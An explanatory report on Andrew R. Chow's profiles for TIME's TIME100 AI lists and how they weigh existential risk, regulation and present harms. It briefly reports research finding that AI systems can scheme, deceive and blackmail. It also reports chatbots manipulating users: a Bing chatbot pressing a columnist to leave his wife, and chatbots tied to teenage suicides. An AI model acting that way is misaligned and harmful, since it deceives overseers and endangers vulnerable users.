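# Andrew R. Chow's Profiles for the TIME100 AI Lists

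## What is the TIME100 AI, and what part has Andrew R. Chow played in it?

The TIME100 AI is an annual list in which the American magazine TIME names the 100 people it judges most influential in artificial intelligence. The first list appeared in September 2023 and the fourth in August 2026. Each person gets an entry, usually a few paragraphs long, that explains why they are on the list. Colleagues occasionally share an entry, as three OpenAI executives did in 2026. Most entries credit a writer, and Andrew R. Chow, a technology correspondent at TIME, is credited with entries on all four lists.

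Chow covers crypto, AI, tech regulation and culture, according to TIME's page about him, *Andrew R. Chow*. In February 2023 he and a fellow correspondent, Billy Perrigo, wrote TIME's first cover story on generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images and video. They called the shift to generative AI "the most important technological breakthrough since social media". Sam Jacobs (2023), the magazine's editor in chief, quoted that line when he introduced the first list in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. By August 2025 Chow and Perrigo were writing a newsletter, In the Loop, which TIME (2025) mentioned in the editor's letter for the third list.

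Much of Chow's reporting in 2026 has been about people harmed by the AI industry. He has written about injured workers at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Oracle employees who say they helped develop the AI that displaced them, and a lawsuit blaming Google's Gemini chatbot for a man's suicide. His more recent entries for the list cover similar subjects.

The list began in 2023, when TIME was already giving a lot of space to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In March the magazine ran an essay by the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky. In May it published an issue with a cover about whether AI could mark the end of humanity. The issue went online days after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a joint statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. One signatory was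 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Jacobs called "perhaps the most powerful person in AI today". So the people who built the list knew the argument about extinction well, and they included some of the people who had made it.

### How TIME makes the list

Jacobs gave the fullest account of how the 2023 list was made. Editors and reporters spent months gathering recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut hundreds of nominations down to the final group. They also interviewed nearly everyone on the list. The list included critics as well as chief executives by design. Naina Bajekal, then an executive editor, led the work and said she wanted a mix of industry leaders, people outside the companies who deal with the ethical questions, and innovators who apply AI to social problems.

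Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed took over leadership of the staff for the second list, in 2024. The staff interviewed their own sources and, in a small change of method, also consulted people from the 2023 list, according to TIME (2024). Of the people on the 2024 list, 91 had not been on the previous one.

Javed oversaw the 2025 list, on which only 16 people had appeared in an earlier year. In its press release, TIME (2025) described months of research and recommendations from industry leaders and "dozens of expert sources". Javed was lead editor again in 2026. In *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, Jacobs (2026) presented that year's list, the fourth, as "the best new additions" to a community of AI leaders. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* that TIME wanted the 100 people who best represented the year's important trends.

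Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was on the first three lists but not the fourth. His absence in 2026 doesn't mean the editors think he lost his influence, since they were mainly looking for new people to add. Their letters of 2023, 2024 and 2025 give no scoring rule or definition of influence. The list is an editorial judgment that starts from expert recommendations, and nobody outside the magazine could rerun the selection to check the result.

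TIME sorts the unranked entries into four categories: Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, gives the same four for the newest list. Leaders are mostly heads of companies, and Innovators are mostly founders, scientists and artists, but the category is a weak guide to what sort of person an entry describes. The Innovators in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) include Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission.

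Chow is credited as a reporter on the two most recent lists. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) credits Javed as lead editor, along with six other editors and eleven reporters, including Chow. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) credits seventeen reporters, again including Chow, and eight editors besides Javed. Javed also wrote several entries herself, including the 2025 one on Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, but the credits give Chow no editing role in either year.

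A byline is therefore not evidence that Chow chose the person. He may well have suggested some of the names, because Jacobs wrote that both reporters and editors took recommendations in 2023, but the letters don't link any choice to a particular reporter. If an entry reports that an investor wants less regulation, that is the investor's view in Chow's words, apart from any changes his editors made. The magazine decided to put the investor on the list.

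### Chow's entries, year by year

Chow has at least 38 entries across the four lists. The counts below are minimums because they cover only the first 50 entries of each list in TIME's order, plus eleven more from 2025 that appear in TIME's archive of his articles, *Andrew R. Chow*, with dates of August 26 and 27 of that year.

| List | Leaders | Innovators | Shapers and Thinkers | Known entries |
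|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Marc Andreessen, Aidan Gomez, Kevin Scott, Mustafa Suleyman | Charlie Brooker, Holly Herndon, Grimes, Stephanie Dinkins, Sougwen Chung, Lilly Wachowski, Noam Shazeer, Linda Dounia Rebeiz, Richard Socher | Alondra Nelson | At least 16 |
| 2024 | Rohit Prasad | Mira Murati, Lina Khan, Willonius Hatcher | No known entry | At least 4 |
| 2025 | None | Natasha Lyonne, Rick Rubin, Sam Rodriques, Ana Helena Ulbrich | Fei-Fei Li, Pope Leo XIV, David Sacks, Marsha Blackburn, Alex Bores, Joshua Kushner, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, Dávid Jancsó, Latanya Sweeney, Karen Hao, Elliston Berry, Megan Garcia | At least 16 |
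| 2026 | A.G. Sulzberger | Daniel Nadler | No known entry | At least 2 |

Nelson and Li are Shapers. The archive gives no category for the other eleven people in the 2025 row, but none of them is among that year's Leaders or Innovators, so each must be a Shaper or a Thinker.

The last column does not establish that Chow's contribution fell, recovered and fell again, because the counts of Shapers and Thinkers are incomplete. The first 50 entries include every Leader and Innovator of each year, but only three Shapers in each of 2023, 2025 and 2026, and ten Thinkers in 2024. Among Leaders and Innovators, where the record is complete, Chow's share did fall. He wrote 15 of 47 entries in 2023, 4 of 40 in 2024, 4 of 47 in 2025 and 2 of 47 in 2026. But 12 of his 16 known entries for 2025 are for Shapers and Thinkers, the categories with the thinnest counts for 2024 and 2026, so his totals for those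 two years could be a good deal higher than the table suggests.

The complete part of the record supports the narrower claim that Chow has written much less about company leaders since the first list. He wrote six of the 24 Leaders entries in 2023 and two of the 61 on the three lists since.

### Who writes about whom

Chow has 16 bylines among the first 50 entries of TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), more than twice as many as any colleague. Perrigo comes next with seven, one of them shared. Half of Chow's 16 entries are about people who ran, founded or financed technology companies. Hoffman and Andreessen are investors, Musk had just founded the AI company xAI, and Scott was Microsoft's chief technology officer. Another seven are about people in the arts, such as the musicians Grimes and Holly Herndon, and Charlie Brooker, the creator of the television series *Black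 Mirror*. Nine of that year's Innovators were artists, writers, musicians or filmmakers, and Chow wrote about all but two of them. His remaining entry is about Alondra Nelson, a researcher and policy adviser.

Perrigo wrote most of the entries on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI startups. He covered OpenAI's Altman in 2023, 2024 and 2025. He wrote the 2023 entry on Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei with Will Henshall, then covered Dario alone in 2025 and both siblings in 2026. The 2026 entry that Altman shares with his colleagues Mark Chen and Greg Brockman has no byline on the list page. TIME's page of articles on the 2026 list credits another reporter, Alex Heath, with a longer feature on OpenAI that came out the day before the list.

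Chow's colleagues also profiled several well-known safety researchers. In 2024 Perrigo wrote about Chris Olah and Amanda Askell, both of Anthropic, and Harry Booth wrote about Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI that spring after leading its work on keeping very capable AI under control. Tharin Pillay wrote the 2025 entry on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about loss of control for years. Because other reporters profiled some of the people whose main professional concern is existential risk, a shortage of the subject in Chow's entries could reflect his assignments rather than his interests, and his entries alone may not show TIME's attitude to AI risk.

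Different reporters sometimes profile the same person in different years, though. Chow wrote about Musk in 2023, Booth did so in 2025 and Perrigo in 2026. Chow also profiled Suleyman, who then ran the startup Inflection AI, for the first list, and Booth profiled him a year later. Some reporters do specialize. Charlie Campbell, for example, has written many of the entries on executives in China and elsewhere in Asia.

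Chow's four known entries for 2024 are too few and too varied to show much of a pattern. Prasad led Amazon's work on advanced AI, Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Khan was a regulator, and Hatcher is an entertainer who makes comedy and music with AI.

By 2025 the mix had changed a lot. Four of his 16 known entries are about people with political or religious authority: Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser; Blackburn, a Republican senator; Bores, a New York state legislator; and Pope Leo XIV. Four more are about people from film and music, among them Lyonne, an actor who co-founded an AI film company, and Crabtree-Ireland, who leads negotiations for the Hollywood union SAG-AFTRA. Two are about people AI has harmed directly. Classmates of Elliston Berry used an AI app to fabricate nude images of her when she was 14, and Megan Garcia lost her teenage son to suicide after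 he became obsessed with a chatbot. The other six are about an investor (Kushner), a journalist who covers OpenAI (Hao), and four people in research or health technology.

The two known entries for 2026 are split the same way as the earlier ones. Sulzberger is the publisher of The New York Times, and Nadler runs OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI search tool for doctors. The reporting team around Chow has also grown. According to The State of AI (2026), Jacobs announced in his letter for the fourth list that TIME was adding AI reporters in London and elsewhere.

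## How do Chow's profiles of company leaders and investors treat safety?

Chow usually mentions some danger from AI when he profiles a company leader or investor, but he gives it little space and rarely includes anyone who disagrees with his subject. He is hardest on Marc Andreessen, weighing Andreessen's optimism about AI against his fund's investments in it, but he doesn't examine Elon Musk's fears about AI in the same way.

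This comparison covers Chow's 2023 entries on Musk, Andreessen, Aidan Gomez and Kevin Scott, and his 2026 entry on Daniel Nadler. The entries are roughly 200 to 500 words long, so some of the gaps may be due to lack of space. The comparison excludes his entries on Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman, Noam Shazeer, Rohit Prasad, Mira Murati and Joshua Kushner, and the pattern may not hold for them.

| Entry | Danger | Who raises it | Does a critic answer the subject? | Safety measure |
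|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI destroys civilization; OpenAI moves too fast | Musk, and unnamed critics of OpenAI | No | A pause in AI development |
| Andreessen | "Doom", with no details | Chow | Only Chow himself | None |
| Gomez | A threat to human existence | Chow, to report that Gomez rejects it | No | None |
| Scott | A chatbot's disturbing conversation with a journalist | Chow | No | A change to the chatbot's code |
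| Nadler | None from AI | Nobody | No | Reliance on medical journals, privacy compliance, doctors still in charge |

### Claims and financial interests

In June 2023 Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay titled "Why AI Will Save the World". Chow's entry for TIME begins with Andreessen's 2011 essay, "Why Software Is Eating the World", which Chow treats as a prediction that came true. He quotes the 2023 essay's claim that AI could be "a way to make everything we care about better", then writes that Andreessen "is selling a vision of the future in which he is heavily invested".

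Chow supports this with figures from the news site The Information. The fund invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Its investments totaled hundreds of millions of dollars and included OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Chow adds that Andreessen had used his prominence to argue against regulation that might constrain such companies. Andreessen therefore stood to gain from the policy he was promoting.

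Next Chow checks Andreessen's record as a forecaster. His fund had been one of the main drivers of a crypto bubble that burst in 2022. Bitcoin hadn't replaced cash, and Coinbase, a crypto exchange in which Andreessen had invested heavily, hadn't replaced banking, "or at least, not yet". This is a better test than his financial interest, which is a reason to be wary of what he says about AI but can't show that he is wrong. He may have invested because he believed it. A failed forecast is at least evidence about his judgment, although one success and one failure barely amount to a track record.

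Neither test is relevant to whether AI is dangerous. Chow quotes one phrase from the essay and none of its reasoning. He mentions risk only in his last sentence, where he writes that Andreessen's conviction and money will help decide whether AI leads to utopia or doom. He doesn't describe the doom, quote anyone who expects it, or name a rule that Andreessen opposed.

In 2023 Chow counted Character.AI among the fund's "massively successful" investments. But several families have since sued the company over the deaths of teenagers, as Campbell, Chow and Perrigo (2025) reported in *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year*. One of the parents is Megan Garcia, whom Chow profiled in 2025. Shazeer, whom he profiled in 2023, co-founded the company. The same story describes how Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became one of President Trump's top AI advisers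 and argued for cutting red tape.

Chow opens TIME's *Elon Musk* by calling Musk "deathly afraid of AI" and adds that he is "aggressively aiding its development". He traces the fear to the early 2010s, when Musk became interested in how AI might benefit or destroy humanity and put millions of dollars into the startup DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk worried that Google wouldn't take safety seriously. He and Sam Altman founded OpenAI partly to counter Google's dominance and partly to pursue what they "considered a more responsible approach" to artificial general intelligence, which Chow defines as a hypothetical system that can do anything the human brain can.

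Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. By 2023 he was calling the company a "profit-maximizing demon from hell" and complaining that ChatGPT was "politically correct". He promised a chatbot of his own, TruthGPT, and in July he announced a new company, xAI.

Chow spends a few sentences on the danger Musk sees in AI. He reports that Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and quotes him telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that AI has "the potential of civilization destruction". Musk compares AI with badly designed aircraft and badly made cars, but doesn't explain how it would destroy a civilization. Chow doesn't add an explanation from researchers who shared the worry, or a response from those who thought it overblown. He also doesn't say what xAI would do to make its own systems safe.

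Musk had a financial interest too, and Chow reports most of the facts that show it. Musk called for a pause in March and announced a competitor to OpenAI in July. The letter calling for the pause asked for a halt of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. That halt would have held OpenAI back while letting a new competitor catch up. Chow gives both dates but never connects them. He concludes that Musk stands out for the tension between his "contradictory views" on AI's risks and rewards. This is kinder to Musk than describing a conflict of interest, because a person with contradictory views may be sincere about both.

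There is a reasonable case for treating the two men differently. Andreessen's opinions match his financial interests. Musk's warnings partly conflict with his, and by Chow's account he was worried years before he started xAI, so money can't be the whole explanation. Chow also mentions the rivalry with Google, but the rivalry with OpenAI was more relevant in September 2023. A sentence on how a pause might help xAI would have applied the same test to Musk as to Andreessen.

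Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, opposed a pause. In the month the first list came out, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he also considered such calls "anti-humanist". He expressed these views separately from Chow's entry on him. He had co-founded Suleyman's startup, Inflection AI, so he also had money at stake in continued development. Suleyman has since become chief executive of Microsoft AI, according to Fortune (2025), and no longer runs a startup competing with the biggest companies.

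Gomez rejects existential risk more bluntly than anyone else in the five entries. At 20, he co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2023 he ran Cohere, which helps businesses add AI to their products. Chow writes that Gomez "dismisses AI doomerism" and has called the idea that AI threatens human existence "absurd". Chow doesn't challenge this view or give a reason for it, and moves straight on to Gomez's hope that people will deal with every website by talking to a language model.

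Cohere had raised $270 million that year at a valuation of more than $2 billion, so Gomez's financial interest was at least as direct as Andreessen's. Chow reports the figures without connecting them to Gomez's opinion. He also names an obvious critic, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as one of Cohere's backers, but leaves out that Hinton had quit Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The entry does disclose that Salesforce, whose chief executive Marc Benioff owns TIME, had invested in Cohere.

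### Incidents and safeguards

Of the five entries, only the one on Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, deals with an AI system that had already gone wrong. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a race starts today". Later that month the chatbot demanded that Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, leave his wife for it. Chow calls this "a major AI hiccup". He reports that Scott described the conversation to The Verge as an "outlier" but immediately had the code changed to prevent similar conversations.

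This is the most concrete safety measure in any of the five entries, but Chow doesn't say what the change was, whether it worked or whether anyone had warned Microsoft beforehand. He opens with the race and turns to Roose a paragraph later, but doesn't ask whether haste contributed to the failure. The rest of the entry is about Scott's plans for "copilots", AI assistants for tasks from programming to drug discovery, and Chow doesn't mention any risks from them.

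Scott's role in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI also looks more complicated than it did in 2023. Chow credits him with leading the first $1 billion investment in 2019. A year earlier, Scott had wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back". Scott testified about the email in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit mission, GeekWire reported. Musk's lawyers cite the email to support their allegation that Microsoft knew about that turn before it invested billions.

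Mistakes by Nadler's search tool, OpenEvidence, could injure patients. In TIME's *Daniel Nadler* (2026), Chow reports that more than a million US clinicians use it and that the company counted 38 million consultations in July 2026. If one in a thousand produced a wrong answer, that would be 38,000 wrong answers in a month. Chow gives no error rate and doesn't discuss what happens when the tool is wrong.

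Chow writes that there are plenty of reasons to be skeptical of health-tech startups. But the example he gives, from Nadler, is that hospitals have spent millions on tools their doctors never used, which is a commercial failure rather than a danger to patients. His account of the product's safeguards comes from people who like it. Sudheesha Perera, a resident doctor at Yale, values that it relies only on top scientific journals and complies with privacy law. Nadler emphasizes that it can't replace doctors. Chow doesn't quote any doctors who distrust it or researchers who have tested it.

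Chow should also have examined OpenEvidence's finances more closely. The company raised $250 million in January in a round led by DST and Thrive Capital, the firm of Joshua Kushner, whom Chow had profiled the year before. OpenEvidence says its annualized revenue passed $100 million last year, mostly from selling ads to pharmaceutical companies, which have an obvious interest in what doctors prescribe. Chow reports the revenue in his last paragraph and then ends on Nadler's wish to keep the product free. He doesn't ask how the company keeps the ads from influencing the answers, although he had raised that kind of question about Andreessen three years earlier.

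### The 2025 Person of the Year story

TIME's December 2025 Person of the Year story, which Chow wrote with Charlie Campbell and Billy Perrigo, is far longer than his profiles and covers present harms much more thoroughly, though it doesn't show which passages are his. The reporters give the most attention to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They quote his father and the family's lawyer, describe the chat logs in the lawsuit, and include OpenAI's response that Raine had misused the product. OpenAI calls conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare", but they point out that its own figure of 0.07% of weekly users for signs of psychosis or mania amounts to about half a million people. They also examine financial motives more closely than Chow did with Andreessen, explaining that AI companies need subscribers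 to pay for training and so have a reason to make chatbots hard to put down. On jobs, they include both the warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that unemployment could reach 20% and the prediction from Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AI will lead to more hiring. The story discloses ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Existential risk gets much less space. The reporters write that researchers have found AI systems can scheme, deceive and blackmail, and that such systems may eventually outcompete humans, but they add that AI's "ruling class" now uses the "doomers" as a punch line. On whether humans can keep control, they quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who still sees "significant risk".

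## How do Chow's profiles of researchers, lawmakers, artists and harmed people treat risk?

Outside the company profiles, Chow writes mostly about present harms, such as fake nude images, a teenager's suicide, biased systems and lost work. His entries on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, and Chinasa T. Okolo, a computer scientist, don't mention extinction or loss of human control, although both deal with attempts to make AI safer. He also doesn't lead with those dangers in nine other profiles from the 2025 list.

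The comparison uses those two entries and nine introductions, plus what some of these people have said in testimony, speeches and press statements. An introduction shows what Chow put first about someone, but not whether he later gave an opposing view. The comparison leaves out his entries on Lina Khan, Fei-Fei Li, Stephanie Dinkins and Grimes.

### Regulation and the ten-year freeze

Alondra Nelson led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy when it released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Her employer, the Institute for Advanced Study, quotes Chow's 2023 entry in *Alondra Nelson Named to TIME's Inaugural TIME100 AI List*. Chow writes that the blueprint "is not binding by law or enforceable", but that Nelson hopes AI builders and policymakers will abide by it. Khan, whom he profiled a year later, had more power because the Federal Trade Commission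 can take companies to court.

By 2025 states were writing binding rules for AI. Republicans in Congress wanted to stop them for ten years, and put a freeze on such rules into the package that President Trump called the "Big, Beautiful Bill". In *Marsha Blackburn*, Chow (2025) writes that the freeze would have severely punished any state that passed laws regulating AI.

Chow gives an argument from each side, which he didn't do in any of the five company profiles. Industry insiders said a conflicting patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation, and critics said the freeze would leave the public vulnerable to many AI harms. He gives each argument about a sentence and doesn't name anyone who made it. The critics' case interested Blackburn because she already worked on children's safety online, which AI deepfakes threaten, and on issues affecting Nashville's music industry.

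She first tried to negotiate exceptions for both with Ted Cruz, the Texas senator leading the campaign for the freeze. After loud criticism, especially from child-safety advocates, she withdrew her support and said the provision could "allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate then rejected it 99 to 1.

Chow concludes that any new state laws would owe their existence "in no small part" to Blackburn. That is probably fair, since by his account the freeze couldn't survive without her vote, but it gives too little credit to the advocates whose criticism came before she changed her mind. He also reports that she announced a run for governor of Tennessee that August, but doesn't ask whether her ambitions influenced her defense of a Tennessee industry. He doesn't ask a similar question about Musk either.

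Senator Marsha Blackburn's defiance of her party looks narrower now. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by her office in December, summarizes a bill that would write a Trump executive order into law and "create one rulebook" for AI. Her office complains about a "patchwork" of state rules, the word Chow had used for the industry's argument, and promises to protect children, creators and conservatives. Her position may not have changed much, since she seems to have objected to blocking state rules without putting national protections in their place.

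Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-authored the RAISE Act, the kind of law that the freeze would have blocked. Chow opens the Bores entry by explaining that state legislators matter so much because the US is nowhere near passing national legislation on AI safety. The RAISE Act passed both houses of the New York legislature in June 2025. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing models with catastrophic risk, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). The bill defined "catastrophic" as mass casualties or billion-dollar damages.

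Of the lawmakers Chow profiled, Bores comes closest to worrying about existential risk. In July 2025, Sam Altman warned about AI's growing ability to create biological threats. Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who introduced the RAISE Act with him, replied in *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) that "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now". A weapon that killed thousands of people would be a catastrophe without threatening the species, so the case for the act only partly overlaps with the argument about extinction.

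In the Blackburn entry, though, Chow says only that the act "regulates frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. Anyone who read only that entry would think the fight over the freeze was mainly about children and musicians. Bores had objected to the freeze on broader grounds. Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* that AI evolves too rapidly to be "declared 'safe' and then left unmonitored for a decade".

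Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before signing it in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Alex Bores*. A Verge headline from that month, listed in Wikipedia's references, called the bill "defanged" and said that universities had joined the push against it. Bores later lost his primary for Congress. Common Dreams connects the defeat with Leading the Future, a political group that targets candidates who support AI regulation. But the race was crowded, and his loss doesn't show that the group's opposition decided it.

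David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wanted the government to do less. Chow introduces him in TIME as "Silicon Valley's man on the inside in Washington", implying that he represents the tech industry's interests. Sacks stresses the danger of losing to China. When Trump introduced an executive order limiting state regulation of AI in December 2025, Sacks was at his side, insisting that government get out of Silicon Valley's way if the US hopes to win the race for superintelligence, according to *What does Trump's AI czar want?*. That month AFP's *David Sacks* (2025) quoted supportive posts about him from Altman and from Marc Benioff, TIME's owner. Chow's introduction, published four months earlier, does not defer to Benioff's opinion.

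The order revived part of what the failed freeze was meant to do. The White House followed it with recommendations to Congress in March 2026, but states have continued to pass AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2026 Congress still had no national framework, though Washington was getting closer to one every day, according to a commentary in Fortune. Some of the pressure for rules comes from Trump's own supporters. In May 2026, Chow reported in TIME that a group of MAGA leaders had asked the president to impose guardrails on AI.

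### Research and criticism

Chow's entry on Okolo, one of the Thinkers of 2024, brings his known total to at least 39. Okolo, a Nigerian-American fellow at the Brookings Institution, contributed passages to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. Chow (2024) names more harms in the two paragraphs of *Chinasa T. Okolo* than in any of the five company profiles. He writes that communities in the Global South risk falling behind technologically, suffering from biased systems or losing control of their data. He mentions harassment on microlending platforms, but he also lists benefits for African countries, such as detecting floods and crop diseases.

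Okolo's remedy is policy work, including contributions to the AI strategies of the African Union and Nigeria. Chow doesn't quote anyone who disagrees with her, but Okolo provides some balance herself. She is optimistic that AI could help development, but fears that "this competition" could reduce African countries' autonomy and prolong neo-colonial patterns that have hurt their economies. Chow doesn't explain which competition Okolo means or how it would reduce autonomy, which makes her most distinctive warning the hardest to assess.

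She is talking about the autonomy of countries, not people losing control of AI. The report she worked on discusses loss of control as a danger that experts disagree about, but Chow mentions the report only as one of her credentials.

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, focuses on privacy and the misuse of data. Chow begins with the Public Interest Tech Lab, which Sweeney founded in 2021 to give young technologists a place to experiment and to study how technology is shaping society. Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research center, highlights MyPrivacyPolls, a tool that lets whistleblowers warn of unsafe or unjust data practices. The tool is more practical than Nelson's blueprint because whistleblowers can use it without waiting for a company to cooperate voluntarily.

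Karen Hao's contribution is her scrutiny of OpenAI, which she was reporting on years before ChatGPT. Chow calls her book about the company, *Empire of AI*, a "bestselling page-turner". TIME listed her despite its own financial tie to OpenAI. Fei-Fei Li is harder to classify because she co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and also runs a startup, World Labs.

### Injury to individuals

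Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. Chow calls his death "one of the gravest AI-related tragedies to date" and writes in TIME that it came after he became "romantically obsessed" with a chatbot. Steve Friess reports in *Meetali Jain* (2026), his TIME entry on the lawyer who took Garcia's case, that it was a Character.AI chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

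Chow gives the order of events without saying that the chatbot caused the death. But Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that her son's death was "the result of prolonged abuse by AI chatbots". Friess writes that the chatbot "allegedly" encouraged him. Chow's caution was sensible, because the lawsuit was still pending when he wrote and it ended without a verdict. According to Tech Justice Law Project, Jain's organization, a judge let the case proceed on product-liability grounds and allowed claims that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. Character.AI and Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology, settled in January 2026 for an undisclosed sum.

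Garcia also sued Character.AI's co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, as Futurism reported. Chow had profiled Shazeer, then the company's chief executive, for the 2023 list. He wrote Garcia's entry two years later, while she was suing Shazeer over her son's death.

Sewell died five months after the first list came out in 2023, and Garcia filed her lawsuit in October 2024, so this doesn't prove that Chow missed something. But he already knew from the Bing episode in his Scott entry that a chatbot could behave like an obsessive lover. When he counted Character.AI among Andreessen's successful investments, he could have asked what such a chatbot might do to a vulnerable teenager.

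Garcia wants AI companies to stay legally accountable. In 2025 she urged Senator Ashley Moody of Florida to remove the ten-year freeze from Trump's bill, arguing that the freeze would leave families "unprotected from the harms AI poses", Futurism reported. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats that November.

Elliston Berry, also on the 2025 list, helped bring about a federal law. In October 2023 someone used AI to turn innocent photos of girls at her high school in Aledo, Texas, into nude images. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that pictures of nine girls were circulating within a day. Chow writes that "classmates" made and shared them, but Berry told a Senate committee that one classmate had created the images (*Testimony of Ms. Elliston Berry*, 2024).

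She and her mother campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It gives social media sites 48 hours after a notice to remove intimate images posted without consent, and companies had until May 2026 to prepare, according to Texas Public Radio's *Teenage target of sexualized deepfakes fights back with online tools* (2026). Cruz led this bill too, the same year he tried to stop states from regulating AI. A senator can consistently support a national rule against one harm and oppose fifty separate sets of state rules.

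Kauer, writing for the civil-liberties group FIRE in *Government AI regulation could censor protected speech online*, warns that laws like this one could suppress lawful expression. The worry is reasonable because a site with 48 hours to act may find it safer to delete a picture than to check the complaint. But the objection is to the law's remedy, and nobody in this dispute doubts what happened to Berry.

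### Work and art

Chow presents Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the negotiator for the Hollywood union SAG-AFTRA, as a defender of "workers whose livelihoods are threatened by AI". He states the threat as fact in his own voice and calls Crabtree-Ireland's achievements "victories". Crabtree-Ireland's remedy is to bargain over protections.

Natasha Lyonne, the actor who co-founded the AI film company Asteria, is more accepting of risk. "Life is scary", she told TIME (2025), and since AI is already here, "Best we dive in, I think." She names no particular harm, and she has a business reason to want other filmmakers to adopt AI. TIME's editors quoted her in their letter for the 2025 list and announced that the magazine was "diving in" as well. Their enthusiasm and hers aren't evidence of what Chow thinks. His own introduction to Dávid Jancsó, an editor who worked on *The Brutalist*, also expresses no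 alarm. It starts with Jancsó's reputation and the film's ten Oscar nominations.

A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, is much more combative than Lyonne. In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a speech to news publishers in Marseille, he complained of "abuses by AI companies" and said that his profession had been too timid and divided in responding to them. He wants publishers to fight back. Crabtree-Ireland and Sulzberger both represent people whose work AI companies could use or replace, while Lyonne runs a company that makes films with AI, so their attitudes follow their economic positions fairly closely.

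Pope Leo XIV has no such commercial stake. Chow introduces him by noting that his audience is the Catholic Church's 1.4 billion believers, and TIME's editors named him and Bengio among the people on the list who warn about AI. In May 2026, Chow wrote in TIME about how the pope's call to "disarm" AI clashes with Trump's agenda, including on autonomous weapons and regulation.

### Present harms and existential risk

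Chow never discusses existential risk and a present harm together in the seven entries compared in full. Five of these are on company leaders and investors, and the other two are on Blackburn and Okolo. He discusses existential risk in the entries on Musk and Gomez, and mentions it in passing in the one on Andreessen. He discusses present harms in the entries on Scott, Blackburn and Okolo, and neither kind of risk in the one on Nadler. In the nine introductions from 2025, he names a present harm in those for Garcia, Berry and Crabtree-Ireland, and refers to AI safety in general in the one for Bores.

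These seven entries are a small share of at least 39, so the division may be less clear in the rest. In these seven, extinction comes up only in profiles of people with money in AI, and no researcher explains why anyone expects it. That makes the idea easy for readers to dismiss as a billionaire's preoccupation. The present harms are easier to take seriously because Chow ties them to specific technologies and the people they affect.

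Chow's assignments probably explain much of this. Perrigo, for example, wrote the 2024 list's entries on Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence. Chow covers the subject elsewhere. In September 2025 alone, TIME published his report on Anthropic's push for safety guardrails in Washington and a newsletter of his that promoted an interview with Bengio. So a lack of interest probably doesn't explain the omission, but he could have mentioned loss of control in the Okolo entry, or mass casualties in the Blackburn one, in a single sentence.

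## What has been criticised in the list's selections, and how has TIME answered?

Critics have complained that the TIME100 AI leaves out important people, that "influential" covers too many things, and that TIME has financial ties to the industry it is judging. These complaints are about the editors' choices, and none of the critics faults an entry Chow wrote. TIME has answered the complaint about financial ties by describing its disclosures. Its editors' letters of 2023, 2024 and 2025 don't explain any particular omission.

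### People missing in 2023

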